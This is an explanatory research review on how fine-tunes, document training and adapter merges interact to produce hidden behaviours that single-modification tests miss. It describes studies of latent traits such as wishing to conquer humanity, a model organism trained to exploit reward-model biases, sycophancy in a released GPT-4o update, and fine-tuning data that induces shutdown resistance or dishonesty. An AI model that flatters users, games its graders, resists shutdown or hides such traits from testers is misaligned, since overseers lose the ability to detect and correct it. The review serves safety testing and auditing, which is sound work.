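Experiments have produced results like those in the second table. In *Behavioral Couplings*, Hahm, Jin and colleagues (2026) trained models on documents about invented characters with two traits, such as an interest in quantum mechanics and a wish to conquer humanity. They then fine-tuned the models to show only the first trait. Models trained only on the documents showed the second trait in none of 100 responses, and models given only the fine-tuning did not show it either. Models given both showed it in 23 to 93 percent of responses, depending on the character and the model.

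### How a tester can miss the behaviour

The simplest reason is that the model is tested without the partner modification. After the document training, Hahm and colleagues' models showed neither trait, so a tester who looked only at their behaviour would have found nothing.

A test may also include the partner adapter at the wrong strength, and testing both adapters at half strength can hide most of an interaction. Strength matters even for a behaviour that comes from one adapter. Zhou and Rodolà mixed an adapter trained on bad medical advice with a harmless adapter scaled to the same size, in a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model. When the harmless adapter made up a fifth of the mix, the model kept 62 percent of its broad misalignment. At two fifths, it kept 10 percent, so testing only the second mix would greatly understate the misalignment in the first.

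Testing one modification at a time also misses behaviours that depend on the order of modifications. For example, a developer might test a fine-tune on the full-precision model and quantize afterwards, while a user applies the same fine-tune to a copy that is already quantized.

Testing a modification with one typical partner can miss a behaviour that a similar partner would reveal. Hahm and colleagues took one of their document-trained models, which had a hidden wish to conquer humanity, and fine-tuned it on neighbouring traits, such as an interest in chemistry or artificial intelligence instead of quantum mechanics. Each fine-tune taught its own trait, but the hidden trait appeared in only 0 to 10 percent of responses, compared with 49 to 93 percent after the matching fine-tune. The rate was 10 percent with chemistry and zero with artificial intelligence, so whether a tester looked further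 might have depended on which of the two they had picked.

Even with the right model, a tester can also miss a behaviour by asking the wrong questions. Someone who fine-tunes a model to talk about quantum mechanics will test its physics and has little reason to ask about its plans for humanity. Some misalignment appears only when the prompt resembles the training data, which makes it even harder to choose the right questions.

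OpenAI tests many small adjustments to its training process independently, combines them in one model and evaluates that model before release. In April 2025, it released an update to GPT-4o that combined changes involving user feedback, memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but the updated model was sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions, and OpenAI began withdrawing it within days. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the automated tests and a trial with a small number of users had looked good, but none of the deployment tests tracked sycophancy. Some expert testers had said that the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway.

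OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes may together have made the model sycophantic. Its account does not include sycophancy rates for each change alone, so the episode could equally be explained by several small effects adding up or by an interaction between the changes.

### Testing only the finished model

The opposite mistake is to test only the model that people will use. This fills the fourth cell and leaves the other three empty. If the finished model urges users to stop their medicine in 64 percent of answers, the starting model may already have done so, one adapter may be responsible, or the two adapters may interact. The right repair depends on the cause. Removing either A or B fixes the second pair above, but neither would help if the fault lay in the starting model.

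A developer who tests before and after every step does better, but still doesn't test every combination. If A is added first, the developer tests the starting model, the model with A and the model with both, but never the model with B alone. The developer can tell that the behaviour appeared when B was added, but not whether B would have caused it without A. They may therefore discard a B that is harmless by itself and keep an A that will interact with another modification.

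Finding the cause of a problem afterwards can take weeks, even for a company that controls every part. In March 2026 users began complaining that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, had got worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the complaints to three changes, which reached different users at different times and together looked like a broad, inconsistent decline. One was an instruction to keep answers short, added to the system prompt, the text that the model receives before a conversation. Weeks of internal testing had found no problem, but the instruction hurt coding quality in combination with other prompt changes. Anthropic discovered this by running a wider set of tests while removing lines from the prompt to see what each one did, and one of those tests showed a 3 percent drop.

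These were changes to prompts and software, not to weights. A line is easy to delete from a prompt, but removing a fine-tune from the middle of a training sequence usually means repeating all the later training.

A good test result for the finished model also may not hold after further fine-tuning. Hahm and colleagues' document-trained models would have passed, but the hidden trait emerged when they were fine-tuned again. Hahm and colleagues therefore suggest testing a model under a range of further fine-tunes and prompts, as well as in its current state.

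### Who tests what

When different people make the modifications, the four cells may end up with different owners:

| Who | What they may test | Cells they fill |
|---|---|---|
| Base developer | The starting model | $s_0$ |
| Author of adapter A | The model before and after A | $s_0$, $s_A$ |
| Author of adapter B | The model before and after B | $s_0$, $s_B$ |
| Merger | The merged model | $s_{AB}$ |
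| Deployer | The merged model with its prompts and filters | None exactly |

Even if all four scores exist, no one can compute the contrast from them, because each party used its own questions, judge and cutoffs. The deployer's score also doesn't belong in the table, because its prompts and filters are additional factors.

Neumann and Singh, in *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects*, argue that this division is typical of AI supply chains. Each party can generally see and control only the part it manages. Most of the work in their survey of language model audits examined either the models and their separate components or complete applications. Component audits miss how effects combine, and application audits may detect a combined effect but often can't identify its source. Access to the weights helps only partly, because the software around an open model can remain hidden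 from the auditor.

Neumann and Singh propose auditing the "cascade", the way components affect one another along the chain. An auditor would trace changes in behaviour from the model's release to the user, vary the system's configuration, and check whether its safety components still work where they meet other components. The proposal covers prompts, filters and stored user preferences as well as weights. It is a research agenda, and they do not try out such an audit. They also point out that disclosing details of a safety component can help an attacker get around it.

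### Duties to test again

Under the European Union's AI Act, the provider of a general-purpose model that counts as posing "systemic risk" must assess that risk continuously. The Act presumes such risk when training uses more than $10^{25}$ operations. In its *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), the European Commission treats everything a provider does to its own model from the main pretraining run onwards, including quantization and merging, as part of a single model's lifecycle. Continuous assessment may include more thorough checks at regular intervals and before key decisions. Testing the newest version at each of these points could find an emergent combined behaviour, but it would not show which changes had produced it.

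Anyone else who modifies the model becomes a provider only if the change significantly alters the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission treats using more than a third of the original model's training computation as an indication of such a change. Computation grows with the amount of training data, so an adapter trained on a few thousand examples falls far below the threshold, and merging two adapters requires almost no training. The Commission expects that few modifications currently qualify.

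However, the amount of compute used to modify a model is a poor predictor of how much its behaviour will change. Fine-tuning on a small amount of insecure code was enough to make GPT-4o broadly misaligned. Someone who merges two public adapters will rarely count as the provider of the merged model, even though they may be the first to have it and the only one able to test it.

The guidelines aren't legally binding, but they will guide the European Commission's enforcement, according to its *Learn more about the guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025). Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has had the power to evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine providers up to 3 percent of global turnover or €15 million, as Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*.

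Companies that build a model into a product have separate duties for the whole system, which are strictest for uses the AI Act calls high-risk. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (June 2026), a report from the Brussels think tank CERRE, notes that lawmakers have postponed the high-risk rules to late 2027 or 2028. When the report came out, the Commission's AI Office was still writing guidance on what counts as a substantial modification and how responsibility is divided along the supply chain.

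Some companies have adopted their own rules for re-testing. Anthropic now runs a broad set of tests on each model for every change to Claude Code's system prompt, and continues to measure the effect of individual lines. OpenAI said after the sycophancy episode that it would add tests for sycophancy and let behaviour problems block a release. METR (2025), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, published a sample safety framework that developers can use when writing such rules. The framework sets points during development and deployment that trigger lighter or full evaluations. It also includes open-ended testing for unexpected behaviours, which is the most relevant part here because developers can't write a specific test for a behaviour they don't expect.

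### When single-factor tests are enough

Single-factor tests are useful and need few models. Ten modifications require ten models plus the starting model, while the number of possible combinations grows much faster than the number of modifications. These tests catch large direct effects, including emergent misalignment, and a tester will need their results to measure an interaction later.

Testing models separately can also predict fairly well how their merge will behave. In *When Safe Models Merge into Danger*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) merged ordinary pairs of fine-tuned models from three families and gave them 520 harmful requests. The two Llama 2 models complied with 3.1 and 8.1 percent of the requests, and their merge with 1.9 percent. The Llama 3 models complied with 1.0 and 1.9 percent, and their merge with 3.1 percent. The Mistral models complied with 25.0 and 21.9 percent,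 and their merge with 24.0 percent. When Zhou and Rodolà merged two adapters that both caused broad misalignment, the result showed 83 to 96 percent of the misalignment predicted by linear interpolation between the two original rates.

These results cover only a few pairs, scored on behaviours the testers already had in mind. To justify testing one modification at a time for a whole class of modifications, someone would have to draw pairs at random from those that people actually combine, then ask the same questions of the model with neither modification, with each alone, and with both. The modifications should be applied at the strengths and in the orders used in practice, and some questions should concern behaviours that none of the modifications targets.

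The tester would also set a margin beforehand, such as requiring the additive prediction to be within five percentage points of the measured rate, and show that the contrasts are small enough to meet it. Finding no statistically significant interaction isn't enough, since large interactions often go undetected in small samples. The number of pairs tested also matters, because even if 60 random pairs all stay within the margin, as many as 5 percent of the pairs in the class could still exceed it.

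Li and colleagues designed components that each pass safety checks alone but fail when combined. Testing a random sample of ordinary pairs can't rule out interactions that someone designed.

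## Can training on documents make a later, harmless fine-tune bring out an unrelated behaviour?

It can in controlled experiments. The clearest case is the October 2026 work by Hahm and colleagues, in which fine-tuning on one trait of an invented character also brought out the character's other trait. Other researchers had already built models that misbehave only after further fine-tuning, but they trained them directly for that result. Hahm and colleagues used plain next-token prediction in the first stage, as in pretraining.

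### Three invented characters

Hahm and colleagues gave each character one trait for the fine-tune to teach and a second that it would leave alone:

| Character | First trait (fine-tuned) | Second trait (never fine-tuned) |
|---|---|---|
| Acaciawl | Prefers owls | Prefers acacia trees |
| Quanquer | Is interested in quantum mechanics and quantum computing | Aims to conquer humanity |
| Ducky | Explains science like a friendly rubber duck | Urges users to give up human friends for its own company |

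For each character, Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash wrote 1,000 documents in six styles, including encyclopedia entries, news articles and excerpts from novels. The researchers mixed these with the same number of words of educational web text, about 900,000 in total, and trained all of the model's weights on the mixture.

The second stage trained a LoRA adapter on 1,000 question-response pairs that showed only the first trait. For Quanquer, the questions were about favourite fields of research and the responses named quantum mechanics and quantum computing, with no mention of conquest in either.

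To score a trait, the researchers asked ten questions that invited it without suggesting it, such as what the model's ultimate goal was. They sampled ten responses to each question, and Gemini 3.1 Pro judged all 100. They did this with two models, Alibaba's Qwen3.5-9B and OpenAI's gpt-oss-20B. The expression rates for the second trait were:

| | No documents | Documents |
|---|---|---|
| **No fine-tune** | 0% | 0% |
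| **Fine-tune on the first trait** | 0% | 23–93% |

The bottom-right cell covers six pairs of model and character. The results from 49 percent upward are all from Qwen3.5-9B. Two other judges, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, rescored the same responses. In their scores, the second trait also appeared only after both stages, at rates of 25 to 93 percent. The documents barely affected Qwen's general ability, lowering its scores on two standard tests by at most 2.2 percentage points.

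The interaction contrast is therefore between 23 and 93 percentage points in probability. It is unknown in log-odds, because none of the other three rates is distinguishable from zero.

### Which fine-tunes bring out the second trait?

To test whether the document-trained Qwen model would show the second trait after any further training, Hahm and colleagues fine-tuned it on neighbouring traits instead. As the previous section described, the Quanquer model rarely spoke of conquest after a fine-tune on chemistry or artificial intelligence. Results for the other characters were similar. A fine-tune on eagles brought out the acacia preference in 9 percent of responses, and one on cats in none. A fine-tune on explaining science like Mickey Mouse led the model to discourage friendships in 4 percent of responses, and one on explaining it like a classroom teacher in none. Each fine-tune taught its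 own trait perfectly.

The Acaciawl result is weaker evidence than it looks, because the instructions for writing its documents included a rule that anything preferring another animal to the owl also prefers another tree to the acacia. The researchers therefore wrote some of the selectivity into the training data. The instructions for Quanquer and Ducky had no such rule, so their low rates are stronger evidence.

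Swapping the trained trait and the trait it brought out did not always work. When Hahm and colleagues fine-tuned on the acacia preference, the owl preference appeared in 100 percent of responses, and fine-tuning on conquest brought out the interest in quantum mechanics in 97 percent. But a fine-tune that discouraged friendships never brought out Ducky's rubber-duck voice. They suggest that the training responses, written in an ordinary voice, may have taught the model not to use the duck voice, but they did not test this explanation separately. A tester who tries a suspected pair of traits in only one direction could miss the link.

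### Links that chain

The two traits don't have to appear together in any document. In another experiment with Qwen, Hahm and colleagues added 1,000 documents per character that linked the second trait to a third. For example, some described an entity that wants to conquer humanity and to have someone build a Dyson sphere (a vast structure that collects a star's energy) around Polaris. These documents never mentioned quantum mechanics or the name Quanquer.

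The researchers trained the model on both sets together and then fine-tuned it only on the first trait. The third trait appeared as well:

| Character | Third trait | Expression rate |
|---|---|---|
| Acaciawl | Names Gumi, a South Korean city, as its favourite | 100% |
| Quanquer | Wants a Dyson sphere around Polaris | 71% |
| Ducky | Recommends whisky as a birthday present for classmates | 64% |

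Neither the documents alone nor the fine-tune alone produced any of these. Gemini 3.1 Pro checked all 8,098 documents in the three mixtures, including the web text, and found none that gave the first and third traits to the same character. Someone tracing the whisky recommendations could search for documents that mention both whisky and rubber ducks and find nothing.

Chaining also affects how many modifications a tester has to combine. Suppose a developer had trained on the two sets of documents at different times. If the third trait needs both sets and the fine-tune, it appears only when all three modifications are combined, so testing pairs would miss it. The experiment makes this plausible but does not establish it, because the controls removed both sets of documents together. Removing one set at a time would show whether the trait needs both.

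### Unlearning the second trait

Hahm and colleagues could prevent the second trait from appearing. After the document training, they applied an unlearning method called negative preference optimisation to 1,000 example responses that showed the trait. It minimises

$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{2}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}\left[\ln\left(1 + r^{\beta}\right)\right],$$

where $r$ is the probability that the model gives the unwanted response, divided by the same probability in a frozen copy from before unlearning, $\beta$ is a constant, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over the examples. The loss falls as the response becomes less likely, and the push against it gradually weakens. At the researchers' setting of $\beta = 0.1$, the push is still about half its original strength when the response has become 22,000 times less likely.

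Fifty unlearning updates were enough to keep the second trait at zero for all three characters after the later fine-tune, which still taught the first trait at 98 to 100 percent. The researchers knew which trait to unlearn because they had planted it. If nobody has discovered a trait, there are no examples to train against.

### Does fine-tuning select a character?

Hahm and colleagues based their experiment partly on a theory that Marks, Lindsey and Olah of Anthropic set out in *The Persona Selection Model* (February 2026). According to the theory, pretraining teaches a model to simulate many characters, because it must predict text written by and about them. Later training refines one of these characters, the Assistant, which answers users. Each training example makes the Assistant more like the sort of character who would give that response to that prompt, so one can predict the example's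 effect by asking what sort of character that is.

On this account, Hahm and colleagues' documents added a character the model could play, and the fine-tune selected it. Quanquer would not give a response about chemistry, so a chemistry fine-tune selects a different character. The account also fits Ducky's failure in the reverse direction, because Ducky would not discourage friendships in an ordinary voice.

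Marks and colleagues describe training as evidence that makes some hypotheses about the Assistant more probable and others less. A toy calculation with Bayes' rule shows how this could produce Hahm and colleagues' table. Suppose that before either stage, the odds that the Assistant is a quantum enthusiast bent on conquest are one to a trillion, and that the documents raise them to one to a million. Suppose also that this character is 100 times as likely as an ordinary assistant to name quantum mechanics as its favourite field. Each training response that does so multiplies the odds by 100, so four responses multiply them by 100 million:

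| | No documents | Documents |
|---|---|---|
| **No fine-tune** | 1 to 1,000,000,000,000 | 1 to 1,000,000 |
| **Four training responses** | 1 to 10,000 | 100 to 1 |

A tester taking 100 samples from each model would almost certainly see the character only in the last cell, where it would write about 99 percent of the responses. Yet the documents and the fine-tune do not interact in log-odds. The documents multiply the odds by a million and the fine-tune multiplies them by 100 million, whether or not the other is present. If persona selection worked this simply, the combined behaviour would be the sum, in log-odds, of two large effects that are each too rarely visible alone for the tester to detect.

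Real fine-tuning is not exact Bayesian updating, and the documents may instead have created a link that has no effect until the fine-tune uses it. A tester could check this with Acaciawl, because its second trait is close to a one-word answer. The tester could read the probability of "acacia" directly from all four models and compute the contrast in log-odds without sampling.

The theory has some independent support. Marks and colleagues cite a 2023 experiment in which researchers trained a model on many paraphrases of the sentence "An AI assistant called Pangolin responds in German." When told to respond as Pangolin, the model wrote in German, although it had seen no examples of Pangolin doing so. In Hahm and colleagues' experiment, a fine-tune, rather than a name, brings out the behaviour described in the training documents. The "toxic persona" direction that OpenAI found in misaligned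 versions of GPT-4o also fits the theory, because it is active on quotations from morally questionable characters.

Marks and colleagues say they are unsure how complete the theory is. Other researchers attribute the side effects of fine-tuning to ordinary learning from the data or to the geometry of the model's internal activity. Hahm and colleagues leave the mechanism to future work. One easy way to test between the explanations would be to check whether the model also takes on traits that nobody scored, such as Quanquer's claim to be an alien. It should if the fine-tune selects the whole character, but it need not if the model has learned only a link between two behaviours.

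### How far the result carries

The documents in this experiment were unusually direct about the connection between the traits. The instructions for writing them required the writer to present it as real and established, and the Acaciawl instructions called the two preferences a "marker" of the character. Ordinary text more often implies such a connection through many separate examples. The chained traits never appeared together, but the documents stated each link in the chain outright.

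The character also made up half of the first-stage text, and the fine-tune came immediately afterwards. In a real pretraining run, any one character would be a tiny part of the data, and several rounds of other training would follow. Hahm and colleagues leave open whether such links form under those conditions. Their fine-tunes were also artificial because they repeated essentially one behaviour 1,000 times, whereas a company's training data would be more varied.

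The error bars show variation between random samples of responses, not between repeated training runs, so the rates for individual characters may be less stable than they appear. The scores also measure only what the model writes when asked, and a model that gives world conquest as its ultimate goal may not act on it when it has tools and a task. This limitation doesn't apply in the same way to discouraging friendships, because the advice itself is the harmful act.

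Still, the basic finding is hard to dismiss, because it appeared for three characters and in models from two companies, and did not appear in any control.

Those controls are necessary because some fine-tuning data cause unrelated behaviour without any preparatory documents. Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues (2026), in *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects*, built a system that searches for such data automatically. It found 6,575 small datasets that raise the rate of one of eight behaviours, such as resisting shutdown or acting distressed. Many of them read like ordinary training data. When machine-learning researchers read samples from 64 of the datasets, they correctly identified an induced behaviour 63 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. The increases were often modest, and some disappeared when the team repeated the training.

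Ye and colleagues ran their search on one small Qwen model, but 72 percent of the datasets had the same effect in all five other models they tried, so those effects seem to come mainly from the data. The share was only 53 percent among datasets whose effects none of three AI auditors predicted. This suggests that the effects hardest to predict from the data depend more on the model. The six models differed in size and design as well as in earlier training, so the result does not isolate the role of earlier training.

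Such accidents also happen outside the laboratory. Ye and colleagues report that training Claude Opus 4.7 on a dataset of business skills made it more dishonest, which Anthropic discovered only after release. The published account does not establish whether the model's earlier training contributed.

### Spreading a hidden objective on purpose

Researchers had trained models on documents and then more narrowly before Hahm and colleagues did, but they wanted the extra behaviour to appear. *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025) describes a model organism that a team at Anthropic built to exploit flaws in reward models, which grade responses during reinforcement learning. The team trained it on documents describing 52 supposed biases of these graders, such as giving higher scores to recipes that contain chocolate, and then trained it to exploit some of the biases. If it also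 exploited the others, it had probably learned a general aim of pleasing the grader.

Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, repeated this with Meta's 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3. They kept five biases out of the second stage and removed any training example to which those five seemed to apply. They used direct preference optimisation, which makes the better of two responses more likely relative to the worse. The model's exploitation of the five held-out biases rose along with its exploitation of the others.

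After ordinary fine-tuning on the high-scoring responses, the model instead exploited the held-out biases less than it had after training on the documents alone. Sheshadri and colleagues suspect that their filter missed some responses that could have shown a held-out bias but didn't. Imitating those responses would teach the model to ignore the bias. Preference training is less vulnerable to this because, when neither response in a pair shows the bias, the model learns nothing about it from the difference between them. Two fine-tunes built from the same responses can therefore push an unmentioned behaviour in opposite directions.

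The replication also found one internal feature that was active both when the model exploited several different biases and when it processed the documents describing them, which is some evidence of a shared mechanism. But the researchers compared successive stages of one model and didn't include a version that had the preference training without the documents, so an interaction contrast can't be calculated from their results.

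### Model spec midtraining

A developer can also use the effect to make a model safer. *Model Spec Midtraining* (2026) proposes training a model on documents about how it should behave and why, before fine-tuning it on examples of good behaviour. (A model spec is a developer's written description of the behaviour it wants.) The documents are meant to determine what the model learns from the examples, which can't cover every situation.

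Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, reproduced the method and checked whether the two stages interact. In one test, some documents linked a liking for cream cheese to affordability and others linked it to America. A fine-tune on responses favouring cream cheese should strengthen whichever value the documents had linked to it. The researchers computed the interaction contrast for each model and value.

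Across six models and two values, six of the twelve contrasts were clearly positive, one was marginal and five were indistinguishable from zero. The largest was 0.20, for affordability in Mistral's Nemo, while the same model's contrast for America was 0.01. Llama showed the reverse, with its strongest effect for America and none for affordability. In three of the models, the documents about America raised pro-American sentiment more without the cream-cheese fine-tune than with it. A comparison without the documents-only model could have attributed an effect of the documents alone to the combination of documents and fine-tune.

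The method looked stronger in a safety test in which a model acts as an agent and has opportunities to cause harm. Baines and colleagues measured a misalignment rate of 67 percent for Qwen2.5-32B. The rate fell to 48 percent after the fine-tune on good behaviour alone, and to 3 percent when training on the documents came first. For the newer Qwen3-32B, the corresponding rates were 51, 14 and 11 percent, so the documents added little to the effect of the fine-tune.

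### How easily later training overrides the documents

To study larger models, Baines and colleagues invented a world in which an AI clerk assigns crews to trading ships. One set of documents described clerks who follow a charter of fairness rules, and another described clerks who choose the cheapest crew. They then fine-tuned the model on 8,192 assignments where both policies gave the same answer, and tested it on assignments where the two policies differed.

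Two versions of the 110-billion-parameter GLM-4.5-Air received identical fine-tuning but behaved differently because they had been trained on different documents. The one trained on the charter documents followed the charter 90 percent of the time, and the one trained on the profit documents chose the cheapest crew 92 percent of the time. This makes it less likely that Hahm and colleagues' effect is limited to small models, although the behaviours here are much more closely related than quantum mechanics and conquest.

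The researchers then replaced 164 of the 8,192 examples, or 2 percent, with ones that favoured the opposite policy. The charter model's rate of following the charter fell from 90 to 13 percent, and the other model's rate of choosing the cheapest crew fell from 92 to 46 percent. Yet in conversation, the charter model still recited and endorsed the charter about as often as before, so asking it about its principles would not have revealed the change.

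This fragility is a problem for a developer who relies on documents to make a model safe. It is mildly reassuring about unwanted links, since a few examples that contradict the second behaviour might suppress it. But the contradicting examples in this experiment concerned the same task as the test, and a developer fine-tuning a model on quantum mechanics would have no reason to include examples about world conquest.

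The models only weakly adopted rules that appeared in the documents but not in the fine-tune. When the fine-tune demonstrated five of the charter's seven rules, the charter documents raised compliance with the other two from 19 to 53 percent in GLM-4.5-Air and from 26 to 37 percent in a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model. In a second setting, the documents described an imaginary programming language called Python 4, and fine-tuning on some of its rules made the models follow the remaining rules less. Fine-tuning had likewise suppressed the held-out grader biases that documents had taught.

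The effect also depends on the type of later training. In a Gemma model that answered without written reasoning, the charter documents raised charter-following by 34 points after supervised fine-tuning on the ambiguous assignments, but by 8 points after reinforcement learning on the same assignments. Most of these figures come from a single training run per condition.

*Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (O'Brien, Young and colleagues, 2026) tests whether training on documents can contain the effects of bad training data. The team added a new token to the vocabulary of Nvidia's 120-billion-parameter Nemotron 3 Super, then trained the model on documents explaining that AI systems may behave badly when the token is present and behave well otherwise. Next they fine-tuned it on dangerous medical, financial and sporting advice, with the token in the system prompt, and tested it without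 the token.

The model trained on the documents gave risky advice in 21 percent of cases, compared with 49 percent for a model with the same fine-tune and prompts but no documents. Its rate of broader misalignment was 17 percent, compared with 41 percent for the other model. Harmless features of the training data, such as answering in German, still carried over, so the documents had changed which parts of the fine-tune spread.

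However, prompts that resembled the ones used in training brought back some of the misalignment even without the token. The benefit also did not carry over reliably to Nemotron models with 30 billion and 550 billion parameters. O'Brien and colleagues take this as a sign that the method is sensitive to its training settings.

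## What appears or disappears when separately trained adapters are merged?

Merging combines adapters that were trained separately, whereas in the document experiments the second stage of training started from weights that the first stage had changed. The evidence so far suggests that misalignment survives a merge almost intact if both adapters cause it, and fades quickly if only one does. It is less clear how often a merge produces an ability that neither adapter has. The results also depend on the software, because common merging tools don't all compute the same sum.

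### Adding the weight deltas

For two adapters with factors $B_1, A_1$ and $B_2, A_2$, the usual weighted sum of deltas is

$$\Delta W = \lambda_1 B_1A_1 + \lambda_2 B_2A_2.$$

A single adapter can store this sum exactly. Its $B$ is $\lambda_1 B_1$ and $\lambda_2 B_2$ placed side by side, and its $A$ is $A_1$ stacked on top of $A_2$. Combining two rank-16 adapters this way gives one rank-32 adapter.

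Song and Zheng give a bound that helps explain why averaging two fine-tuned models usually leaves a working model. If both sets of weights, $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$, lie near a minimum of the loss, then

$$\mathcal{L}\!\left(\tfrac{\theta_1+\theta_2}{2}\right) \le \tfrac{1}{2}\big(\mathcal{L}(\theta_1)+\mathcal{L}(\theta_2)\big) + \tfrac{c}{8}\,\lVert\theta_1-\theta_2\rVert^2,$$

where $c$ limits how sharply the loss can curve. Models fine-tuned from the same start are close together, so the last term is small. But the loss is itself an average, and a merge that misbehaves on one prompt in a thousand could easily satisfy the bound.

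Two popular rules, TIES and DARE, change the deltas before adding them, as Hugging Face's guide *Model merging* explains. TIES sets the smallest entries of each delta to zero. Then, for each weight, it checks whether the positive or negative changes are larger in total and averages only the changes with that sign. If two deltas change a weight by 0.5 and −0.2, plain addition gives 0.3 and TIES gives 0.5. DARE sets randomly chosen entries to zero and enlarges the rest to compensate. If it keeps a quarter of the entries, it multiplies those by four. Because the choice is random, merging the same two adapters twice with DARE can give two different models, so a tester needs the merged file as well as the recipe.

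### Adding the factors instead

Some software adds the two $B$ matrices, adds the two $A$ matrices, and only then multiplies:

$$(\lambda_1 B_1 + \lambda_2 B_2)(\lambda_1 A_1 + \lambda_2 A_2) = \lambda_1^2 B_1A_1 + \lambda_2^2 B_2A_2 + \lambda_1\lambda_2\,(B_1A_2 + B_2A_1).$$

*LoRA Soups* (Prabhakar, Li and colleagues, 2024) notes that this method introduces cross terms, $B_1A_2$ and $B_2A_1$, which belong to neither adapter. (These are extra weights, whereas the Hessian cross-term comes from how the model responds to the weights.) An adapter's $A$ determines which inputs it responds to, and its $B$ determines what it adds. $B_1A_2$ therefore adds the first adapter's output on inputs that activate the second. If the first adapter writes dialogue for a villain in a game and the second answers medical questions, this term pushes medical answers towards the villain's voice.

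The toy adapter from the beginning has $B_1 = (1, 2)$ and $A_1 = (0.1, 0.3)$, and adds $(0.4, 0.8)$ for the input $(1, 1)$. Suppose the second adapter has $B_2 = (1, 0)$ and $A_2 = (-0.3, -0.1)$, so it adds $(-0.4, 0)$ for the same input. With both strengths at 1, summing the deltas adds $(0, 0.8)$. Summing the factors gives $B = (2, 2)$ and $A = (-0.2, 0.2)$, which add nothing for this input.

If the signs of both $B_2$ and $A_2$ are reversed, the minus signs cancel, so the second adapter alone works exactly as before and the sum of the deltas doesn't change. But the summed factors now add $(0, 1.6)$. The merged model therefore depends on an arbitrary choice of sign that no test of the adapter by itself could detect.

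Three widely used tools describe their methods in Hugging Face's *PEFT welcomes new merging methods*, AdapterHub's *Merging Adapters* and Arcee AI's *mergekit*:

| Tool | Option | What it adds |
|---|---|---|
| PEFT | `linear` | Factors |
| PEFT | `cat` | Deltas, exactly |
| PEFT | `svd` | Deltas, then compresses the sum to a lower rank |
| AdapterHub | `linear` (the default) | Factors |
| AdapterHub | `lora_delta_w_svd` | Deltas, then compresses the sum |
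| mergekit | `task_arithmetic` | Differences between whole models and their base |

PEFT's versions of TIES and DARE also work on the factors unless the user picks an option whose name ends in `_svd`. Predibase's *merging adapters* describes the default in LoRAX, a program for serving adapters, as a weighted average of each parameter, which suggests that LoRAX averages the factors too. Documentation can mislead, since Ludwig's *Multi-Adapter PEFT* describes PEFT's `linear` option as a weighted sum of deltas, which contradicts Hugging Face's own description. A tester can check which description is right by computing the merge both ways and comparing the results with the merged file.

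Merging can also change the adapters' strengths. AdapterHub scales the weights to sum to 1 by default, so two equally weighted adapters get 0.5 each. Adding their weighted factors then leaves each original delta at a quarter of its strength. Taking square roots of the weights first would raise this to a half but would not remove the cross terms.

Keeping two PEFT adapters active at once gives the same output as merging them with `cat`. Someone who tests a pair that way and then publishes a `linear` merge is publishing a model they haven't tested.

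### When both adapters cause the same misalignment

Zhou and Rodolà define their mixtures by deltas:

$$\Delta W(\lambda) = (1-\lambda)\,\Delta W_{\text{adapter}} + \lambda\,\Delta W_{\text{partner}}.$$

To test shared misalignment, the researchers took one adapter trained on bad medical advice and another trained on risky financial advice. Both cause broad misalignment, which they measured with general questions, such as what the model would do if it ruled the world. For the comparison below, they scaled the harmless partner adapters, layer by layer, to the size of the misaligned adapter.

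| Partner | Model | $\lambda = 0.2$ | $\lambda = 0.4$ | $\lambda = 0.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Also misaligned | Qwen2.5-14B | 91% | 96% | 95% |
| Also misaligned | Llama-3.1-8B | 86% | 83% | 92% |
| Harmless | Qwen2.5-14B | 62% | 10% | 1% |
| Harmless | Llama-3.1-8B | 45% | 5% | 1% |

The first two rows show misalignment as a share of the weighted average of the two adapters' own rates, and the last two as a share of the misaligned adapter's rate.

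When an adapter that causes misalignment is merged with a harmless one, misalignment falls much faster than the adapter's strength. At half strength, the medical adapter has almost none of its original effect. But when the other half is the financial adapter, nearly all the misalignment remains. Simple addition inside the model may explain this, although it could look like strong synergy in the expression rates. Earlier research cited by Zhou and Rodolà found that different kinds of bad advice push a model's internal activity in a common direction, so two half-strength pushes would make roughly one full push. The financial adapter also keeps more of its effect when diluted than the medical one does, so it may account for part of the result by itself.

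Turning down a suspect adapter until its misalignment disappears doesn't make it safe to combine with others, because another weakened adapter may add enough to bring the misalignment back.

### When only one adapter is misaligned

Merging an adapter with a harmless one weakens some of its effects more than others. Zhou and Rodolà compared broad misalignment with the narrow harm that the adapter had learned directly. To measure the narrow harm, they rewrote their eight general questions to fit the adapter's field. For example, they changed a question about making quick money so that a doctor was asking it.

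When the harmless partner adapter made up 40 percent of the mixture, the Qwen model with the medical adapter kept 10 percent of its broad misalignment but 37 percent of its narrow harm. Across four misaligned adapters and seven mixing weights, the merged models kept a significantly larger share of their narrow harm than of their broad misalignment in 22 of 28 comparisons, and a significantly smaller share in none. Two other partner adapters, one trained on mathematics and one on retrieval, produced the same pattern in Llama. A second AI judge and a human annotator mostly agreed with the original judge about which answers were misaligned.

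Someone who merges a suspect adapter into a harmless mixture and asks only general questions may therefore find almost nothing wrong, even though the model still gives dangerous medical advice. A tester should also ask questions about the subjects each adapter was trained on.

Broad misalignment may not be inherently more fragile than narrow harm, because the percentage of each that is retained depends on its starting rate. Suppose narrow harm starts at 80 percent of answers and broad misalignment at 30 percent, and dilution lowers the log-odds of both by 2. The rates fall to 35 and 5.5 percent, so the model retains 44 percent of the narrow harm but only 18 percent of the broad misalignment, even though the change in log-odds was the same. Comparing the changes in log-odds would show how much of the measured gap comes from the different starting rates, but the warning to testers holds either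 way.

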